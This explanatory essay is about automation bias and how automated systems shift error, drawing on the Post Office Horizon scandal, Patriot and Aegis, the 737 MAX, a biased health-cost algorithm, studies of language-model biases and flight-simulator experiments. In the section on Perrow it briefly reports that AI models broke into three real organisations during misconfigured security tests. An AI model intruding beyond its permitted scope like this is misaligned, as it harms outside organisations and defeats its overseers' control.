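The British Post Office made a similar mistake with Horizon, a Fujitsu system that kept the accounts of local branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches. From 1999 onwards, faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the losses and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as automation bias, because people at the Post Office preferred an unlikely explanation, that hundreds of subpostmasters were thieves, to the possibility that the software was wrong.

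The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, on the harm to victims and their compensation, in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the human impact "disastrous". According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, prosecutors charged about 1,000 people, of whom all but 50 to 60 were convicted and some 236 went to prison. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* gives a lower count of convictions, more than 700. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that at least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide.

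Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs, and that Post Office officials should have known. Many subpostmasters have testified that helpline staff told them nobody else was having such problems. A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could not find out that others had one too, but Fujitsu and the Post Office had records from every branch.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts again presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants whom the Post Office prosecuted therefore had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

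Most computers work most of the time, but courts see an unusual selection of cases, so the presumption is less reasonable than it sounds. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software reports a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99 percent of the time, but over a year's 520,000 balances it produces 52 false shortfalls. If real theft causes another 52, half of the people accused are innocent. The software's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it is right when it reports that money is missing. A court would need to know how often it reports a false shortfall, but the presumption lets a prosecutor win without showing this.

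In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026.

Much less is settled about who did what inside the Post Office and Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry intends to publish its remaining volumes together and must first let the people it criticises respond. The volumes had not appeared by late November 2026, when Rowe reported that police were concentrating on 15 suspects from a pool of more than 50 people. The police have said they need 210 investigators to have the files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. Thompson may be right that individuals remain responsible when many people are involved,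 but proving who was responsible can take decades.

### Whether organisations can learn to avoid accidents

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued that some organisations will have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

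Perrow thought that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. People on the spot who are free to improvise handle unforeseen problems best, while fast-moving problems need drilled responses under central control. An organisation whose system has both properties cannot fully meet either need, so occasional accidents are "normal", meaning that the system makes them unavoidable. More safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact. In an example from AI development, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

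In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that ought to have had many such accidents but had few. Their best-known case was the aircraft carrier, where jets take off and land within seconds of each other on a short, crowded deck, and much of the crew is young and will soon move on. The researchers found that the crew kept to a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when things got busy, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Several people watched each landing, and even junior sailors could stop one. The crews seemed to combine the two kinds of management that Perrow considered incompatible.

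They also rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him in a formal ceremony.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this research. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to tell whether their habits caused those records or whether less fortunate organisations had the same habits. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, tested both theories on the US military's control of nuclear weapons, which had also looked highly reliable, and found a history of near-disasters. Perrow's theory is also difficult to disprove, because even if a dangerous system runs safely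 for forty years, the theory's defenders can say that the accident has not happened yet.

Robodebt was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because the flaw was simple arithmetic that critics understood by 2016, and officials had years in which to stop. The carrier research is more useful because it suggests what was missing. A carrier's crew learns within seconds that a landing has gone wrong and is endangered by its own mistakes, whereas a benefits department may never learn that a debt was false, and somebody else pays it. To address this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that front-line staff have better ways to report problems and that senior executives spend time serving the public themselves. It is doubtful whether this would work as well as the danger on a flight deck, because the executives would return to their offices afterwards.

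### Patriot and Aegis

Comparing organisations that use similar machines makes it easier to judge how much their habits matter. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify a target as friend or enemy. Each has one mode in which a person must order the shot and another in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

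The US Army preferred to run its Patriot air-defence missile system in automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. Patriot had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three people.

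According to Breaking Defense, the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado was in automatic mode. Much of its software came from an older programme for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile and a miss could kill millions of people. Patriot worked at lower altitudes among many friendly aircraft, but the software still tended to shoot. Neither the operators nor the Army's leaders understood this.

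The Army then stopped Patriot from firing automatically. Crews left the system in automatic mode so that it would keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby. When a faulty sensor reading indicated an incoming missile, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The missile it launched killed an F-18 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The safeguard had created a new way to fail, as Perrow would have predicted, although a crew that understood the modes could have avoided the accident.

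Kahn and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents and a soldier confirmed the wrong target. If so, having a person formally in control did not prevent those errors. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

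The Navy gives people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify a target, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy may be faulty. Yet in July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and expecting an attack, reported a descending military one.

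Kahn and colleagues infer that an organisation's policies can push its staff either to trust a machine that is wrong, as the Army's crews did, or to disregard one that is right, as the Navy's crew did. This is plausible, but two systems and a handful of incidents cannot establish it. The crews fought in different wars and surroundings, and the number of deaths depended mostly on what kind of aircraft each missile hit. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It is also less sceptical than it first appears, because sailors following it would assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact does not identify itself correctly.

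The comparison is part of a wider framework in which Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias into three groups. User factors include users' experience and their confidence in themselves and in the machine. Design factors include how the system displays information and signals its failures. Organisational factors include training, procedures and rules about when to use the system. The framework is useful for deciding what to fix, but the three groups are hard to separate in the Patriot case. Operators trusted the system too much partly because the Army had trained them to, and they misunderstood software that the Army had reused from a different task.

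An organisation may therefore have more control over the first two groups than the division implies, since it trains the users and chooses or approves the design. The Army increased its training after 2003, but Hawley thought the increase was too small. He thinks more automation requires staff with more expertise, because operators who rarely have to intervene need to know the system very well when they do. Organisations often assume the opposite.

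## How automation moves error instead of removing it

The soldiers who operated Patriot in 2003 depended on choices that programmers had made years earlier, for a different kind of war. Every automated system contains choices like these. Many are good, and a system that applies them consistently can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, as the New York bail study suggests. But the mistakes that remain are often harder to find, and the people who make them and the people they affect are often not the same as before.

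### How human choices enter a system

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from the society or organisation around the system, or from the designers' personal views. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or the method. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, because the users or the world differ from what the designers expected. Friedman and Nissenbaum counted only unfair treatment as bias, so a system equally wrong about everybody would not qualify.

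The benefits agency could easily end up with all of these. If its caseworkers distrust casual workers, the person who writes the specification may write that distrust into the rules. The database may have room for only one employer per claimant, so that pay from a second job shows up as unexplained income. A system designed when most claimants had monthly payslips may misread the earnings of someone who delivers takeaways through three apps, even though nobody has changed the code.

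*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) builds on this scheme and observes that statistical methods handle pre-existing bias reasonably well. An analyst can look for it in past records. Emergent bias is harder to catch in advance, because the people it will affect may not be in the records yet.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Designers can also build in an error by choosing the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-documented case, a program that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. The program scores patients by how much their care will probably cost, since sick people generally cost more. But the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly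 because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

Suppose two patients have the same illness. One sees a doctor whenever she needs to, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $8,000. If a program predicts each patient's cost and gives extra help to everyone above $10,000, only the first patient gets it. The program may have predicted both costs to the dollar, so a test of its accuracy would show no error.

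Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the program selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5 percent. The estimate depends on the measure of need, and they used a count of chronic conditions, which is only a rough guide. But the gap is too large for a different count to explain easily. The same software scored about 70 million patients a year in the United States, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study.

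This could happen without anyone disliking Black patients. Insurers already have cost data, and measuring illness takes more work, so cost was the convenient choice.

### When decisions become data

A system's decisions also affect the data its designers later use to update it. Suppose the benefits agency checks 1,000 claims a year for overpayments. Staff pick 600 claims from people with irregular earnings and 400 from people on salaries, because they have always been more suspicious of irregular earners. In fact, 5 percent of claims in each group contain an overpayment, so the checks find 30 among irregular earners and 20 among salaried claimants.

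A system that learns from these counts will attribute 60 percent of overpayments to irregular earners. If the agency divides next year's checks in the same proportion, it will probably find about 30 and 20 overpayments again, which will seem to confirm the original suspicion. If it uses all 1,000 checks on irregular earners, it will find 50 overpayments among them and none among salaried claimants, which will seem to prove it.

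This loop is easy to break, because dividing each group's overpayments by its number of checks gives 5 percent for both. The police may not be able to do this, since they record arrests but seldom record everyone they watched. A small random sample of checks each year would also help, by giving the agency some data not shaped by its suspicions. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* warns that loops are a particular danger in systems that update themselves from people's responses, such as clicks and likes.

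### What language models learn from people

Language models first learn from text that people wrote. Companies then adjust them, partly by asking people to rate their answers. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes the models' cognitive biases to both stages, because the text reflects people's errors and the raters have biases of their own.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) provide good evidence that the second stage matters in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, known as omission bias, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Unlike the people, the models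 also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases reappeared when the researchers gave the models everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version that a company had adjusted to work as a chatbot showed both biases. The unadjusted version did not, and neither did one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. So the effort to make the model behave well seems to have introduced the biases, at least in this model family.

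*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to put it down. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to give it. In the other, the friend is about to go ahead, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it cannot be choosing the outcome it thinks best. The models answered "no" both times in between 6 and 55 percent of scenarios, and within each of three model families the larger model did so less often.

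These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary moral questions, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios where moral theories conflict. On a random sample from their full pool, the average fell from about 30 percent to 17. All eight models were also much less capable than the best available by late 2026.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias of any model, but it most often showed the opposite fault, a bias towards action. In 23 percent of scenarios it answered "yes" both times, favouring intervention regardless of the result. Prompts that made the models state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average but increased the bias towards action.

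Models can be biased in different ways from people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six biases, using 30 business scenarios. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number in the question, went in the human direction. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in every model, although with five scenarios per bias the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same option as a gain or a loss. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual mistakes on classic tests of bias. But those tests appear in many textbooks and articles, so models may pass them because they were in the training data.

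Warnings about bias have sometimes gone further than this evidence supports. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that many biases grow with each new generation of models. They also describe a loop in which biased outputs influence people's decisions, which then feed into the next model's training data. Experiments have tested some of these steps, including one in which people largely adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased hiring system. The claim that the whole loop makes each generation worse is harder to test, and on omission bias, at least, the larger models did better.

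Language models can also bring back the noise that fixed rules remove. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports GPT-4o's answers to 1,000 identical prompts asking whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others. The model answered "yes" 41.5 percent of the time, "no" 30.7 percent, and usually avoided the question in the rest. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, answered "yes" 99.2 percent of the time, so a company that replaced one with the other would change its advice to every customer at once. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

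### From the operator to the designer

Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of how error can move from the cockpit to the design office. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

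On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew brought the nose back up more than twenty times, but MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The following March, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but it assumed that pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault within seconds and flip two switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's test of this assumption. Boeing had moved the tail in a simulator and watched how pilots responded, but it had not simulated a broken sensor, which would also have made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Congressional investigators later reported that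 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left any description of MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and used the switches in time to recover. But Boeing needed nearly every crew to do the same, without preparation, whenever a sensor broke. Blaming the pilots who failed overlooks this requirement. In Bainbridge's terms, the task left to the operators was to handle an emergency that the design had created.

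Moving error to the designer also has advantages, because an engineer has months and a simulator to get a decision right, while a pilot has a few seconds. An organisation should therefore be able to prevent more errors in the design office than in the cockpit, provided it tests its assumptions about pilots as thoroughly as it tests the aircraft.

### From scattered to shared error

Suppose a woman applies to five offices, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same system with that error rate, the chance is 10 percent.

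The total number of errors does not change, however. Suppose 100,000 people each apply to all five offices:

| | Independent offices | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one wrong decision | about 41,000 | 10,000 |
| People whom all five offices fail | 1 | 10,000 |

The shared system spares about 31,000 people from any error, but it wrongly rejects 10,000 everywhere they apply. If one acceptance is enough, as it is for someone looking for a job or a loan, the shared system is far worse. If every wrong decision does separate harm, the comparison is closer and depends on whether five errors do more harm when they all fall on one person than when they are spread across five people. Real offices usually fall between the two columns, because even separate caseworkers see the same incomplete file.

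Shared error also reduces the value of a second opinion. Averaging several people's estimates removes noise only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose *n* judgements each have variance σ², and every pair of them has correlation ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of their sum is *n*σ² from the judgements themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

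σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

If σ² is 400, each judgement is typically off by about 20, and the formula gives:

| Judgements averaged | Variance at ρ = 0 | Variance at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 40 | 256 |
| 100 | 4 | about 242 |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten opinions are worth about as much as one and a half independent ones. Adding another 90 barely helps, and no number of opinions can bring the variance below ρσ², which here is 240.

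Using models from different companies may not fully avoid this, because their errors are often alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may not go away as models improve. However, two careful people who were both wrong would probably also match more than a third of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

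*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula, averaging the three removes only about 15 percent of the variance of a single forecast. People's forecasting errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove 53 percent. The human figures come from earlier research, so different questions may explain part of the gap. When something very unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, so a set with many such surprises will make any group's errors highly correlated.

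Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, though voting would have made up for much of that if their errors had been independent.

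Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with real CVs and job descriptions. Twenty employers each used a language model chosen at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

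In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job, sharing a model had some advantages. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less. With a shared model, people who applied to 30 employers were about twice as likely to find work as people who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random. But employers who all relied on one randomly chosen model were less likely to hire the best-qualified applicants than employers who used different models.

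### From one kind of mistake to another

Many systems produce a score, and somebody has to decide where to draw the line. Moving the line usually exchanges one kind of mistake for another. Suppose that 8,000 of the benefits agency's 10,000 claimants are entitled to the benefit and 2,000 are not, and the agency can choose between three settings:

| Setting | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors |
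|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 160 | 800 | 960 |
| Middle | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Strict | 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 |

The middle setting makes the fewest mistakes, but it is not necessarily the best. Moving from the lenient to the middle setting prevents 400 wrongful grants but causes 240 more wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Someone who thinks that leaving a family without money is ten times worse than a wrongful grant should prefer the lenient setting. Only better information, such as pay figures direct from employers, would let the agency reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

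Twenty caseworkers in effect apply twenty different thresholds, and none of them could say exactly what hers is. Automation replaces these with a single threshold, which is an improvement if the agency publishes it, because the public can then debate it. But one official can also change that threshold in an afternoon. If she moves it from the middle setting to the strict one, the agency can truthfully announce that it has cut wrongful payments by three-quarters, without mentioning that wrongful refusals have tripled.

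The right setting also depends on the task. Patriot's software was written to stop nuclear missiles, which made the system too ready to fire over Iraq.

### From visible to hidden error

Crossed-out sums and a missing page make a paper file look unreliable, but a score of 73 on a screen looks the same whether the data behind it are good or bad. Automation can also leave nobody in a position to complain. In the health-cost case, a patient who never heard about the extra help had no reason to suspect that a computer had passed her over.

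Errors of omission are especially hard to notice when the rest of the work is competent. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models written descriptions of radiology cases. Each case included a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 9 percent. Two Claude models did better, at 48 and 53 percent. A doctor reading a report that omitted the second finding would see a careful discussion of the nodule and no sign that anything was missing.

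People can just as easily miss what they are not looking for. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83 percent of radiologists who were looking for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had put in a chest scan. The study of language models is also preliminary, since Shin generated the cases from templates and used other language models to judge the answers. But it suggests a simple remedy. In 24 test scenarios, a second model with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding. The second model helped because it had a different task, whereas the 15 models in the Colombian test all had the same one.

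Training a model to avoid offensive answers may also hide a bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe research on models that gave favourable descriptions of African Americans when asked about them directly. When the models were given the same content in African American English and in standard English, they were more likely to assign the African American English speakers to low-status jobs and to convict them of crimes. An agency that tested such a model only with direct questions would miss this bias. To find it, the agency would have to compare the model's decisions on texts that differ only in dialect.

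That comparison is much easier to run on a computer than on a person. An analyst can put 10,000 files through a system twice, changing only one detail, and count how often the answer changes. A caseworker given the same files twice would soon notice the repetition. So someone with all the files and permission to experiment may easily find an error that a person with a single file cannot see.

### Repairing a shared error once

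If someone finds a shared error, the organisation may be able to fix it for everyone at once. In 2019 Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the bail study and the health-cost study, argued in *The New York Times* that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The health-cost case supports him. The software's maker confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In their tests, this version reduced the bias by 84 percent. Persuading thousands of doctors to change whom they refer would have taken much longer, and nobody could have been sure it had worked.

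But the researchers could find the error only because they had permission to use records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs. Someone with only the costs, which the program was designed to predict, would have concluded that it worked well. Correcting an error also requires an owner who wants it corrected. The maker of the health software cooperated, but in Robodebt the false debts counted towards the savings that the department had promised.

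The 737 MAX shows the danger of keeping a system in use while it is being repaired. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing began working on new software, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots about the switches. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. The Ethiopian crash came less than five months after the Lion Air crash, and regulators then grounded every MAX. The new software compares both sensors and limits how often MCAS can activate. It now protects the whole fleet, as Mullainathan's argument would predict.

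Language models are harder to repair, because no single line of code contains the bias. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* warns that a bias developers have reduced in one context often returns in another. Developers also have to decide what the model should do instead. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one instead. Neither always swerving nor never swerving is neutral, so whoever corrects the car's bias towards inaction is choosing who gets hit. This objection is weaker for some repairs, such as stopping a model from changing its answer when the options are relabelled, because that behaviour is wrong on any moral view.

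Even a complete fix to the system does not help people whose claims it has already wrongly rejected. The benefits agency would have to identify them, which it can do only if it has kept the data behind each decision and a record of which version of the system made it. It would then have to reopen the claims and pay what it owes.

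## Why people accept wrong recommendations

A caseworker at the benefits agency would have confirmed each of the system's wrong rejections before the letter went out, even though she had the file and the authority to change the result. Sometimes people accept wrong recommendations because they lack time, as was probably true of many of the Robodebt staff who processed debt notices against volume targets. But people also accept them in laboratory experiments, where they have no targets to meet and the evidence against the recommendation is on the same screen.

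Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker refuses a valid claim because the screen displays "refuse". In an omission error, the person misses something the system failed to flag. For example, a caseworker may overlook a claimant's entitlement to a disability supplement because no alert prompted her to check.

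### How to tell bias from agreement

A high rate of agreement between people and a system, as with the Durham police and their risk tool, does not prove bias, because people might have made the same decisions alone. Researchers can measure commission errors by having people judge each case unaided, then again with the system's advice, and counting how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

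Suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 claims alone and gets 850 right, while the system gets 900 right. Some weeks later she decides the same claims with the system's recommendations in front of her:

| | Claims | Claims on which she ends up agreeing with the system | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| She was right, the system wrong | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| She was wrong, the system right | 120 | 100 | 100 |
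| Both were wrong | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 945 | 915 |

She agrees with the system on 94.5 percent of claims, but nearly all of that agreement is harmless or helpful. Commission errors of this kind can occur only on the 70 claims that she got right and the system got wrong, and she abandoned her correct answer on half of them. She still makes 915 correct decisions, more than she or the system made alone. A colleague who confirmed every recommendation unread would get 900 right.

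The size of the bias also depends on the denominator. Her 35 bad switches are 3.5 percent of all her decisions, but 50 percent of those in which she was equipped to catch the system's mistake. If the agency relies on her as a safeguard, it needs the second figure.

Omission errors require a different method. People overlook things without any help from a computer, so researchers have to show that participants would have noticed the problem without the aid. They usually give two groups the same task, one with the aid and one without, and compare what each group misses.

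### The flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first study to do so directly. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced the events and told them what to do.

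The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It gave no instruction on six and a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. A student who doubted an instruction could therefore check it against these elsewhere on the screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
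|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. The students with the aid nonetheless did better overall. When the aid worked, it raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points, and when it missed an event, the rate at which students noticed the event fell by about 38 points. If missing events were its only fault, the aid would have had to miss about a quarter of them before students did better without it, since 0.75 × 13 is roughly 0.25 × 38. This calculation is rough, because students would presumably have stopped relying on an aid that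 failed so often. It also treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for buttons in a laboratory but not for engine fires.

Trained pilots can make the same mistake as the students, who had practised for only ten minutes. Aviation Today describes an experiment in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false message that an engine was on fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

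That experiment had no comparison group, but an earlier one did. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how Mosier and colleagues gave some pilots an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75 percent shut it down, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist.

Adding a second person does not necessarily prevent these errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. However, the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague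 whose only job was to check might have caught more.

### Attention or trust

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort, and people put their effort where they think it is needed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental evidence and proposed an explanation based on attention. When a person has several things to do at once, her manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. She checks the automated task less often, and as long as nothing goes wrong, she has no reason to check it more. The same process can produce complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems, although researchers had usually studied them separately.

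People also make less effort when they share a task. In Aviation Today's example, they clap less loudly in a crowd than alone. Someone who shares a job with a computer may likewise make less effort or feel less responsible for the result. Skitka's simulator data fit this idea, since students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

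The rival explanation is that people believe the machine is more accurate than they are. On this view, a doctor may look carefully at a scan, see nothing alarming and still order a biopsy because she assumes the software has detected something too subtle for her to see. There is some evidence that people start out with such beliefs. In an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, most participants expected an automated aid to far outperform a human one before they had seen it work. Participants who then learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even though the researchers had told them it had made twice as many errors as the participants themselves.

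Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a damaged aircraft with two engines. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges indicated that it was normal and the second was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the problem. In one version, the computer was right 50 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they split about evenly.

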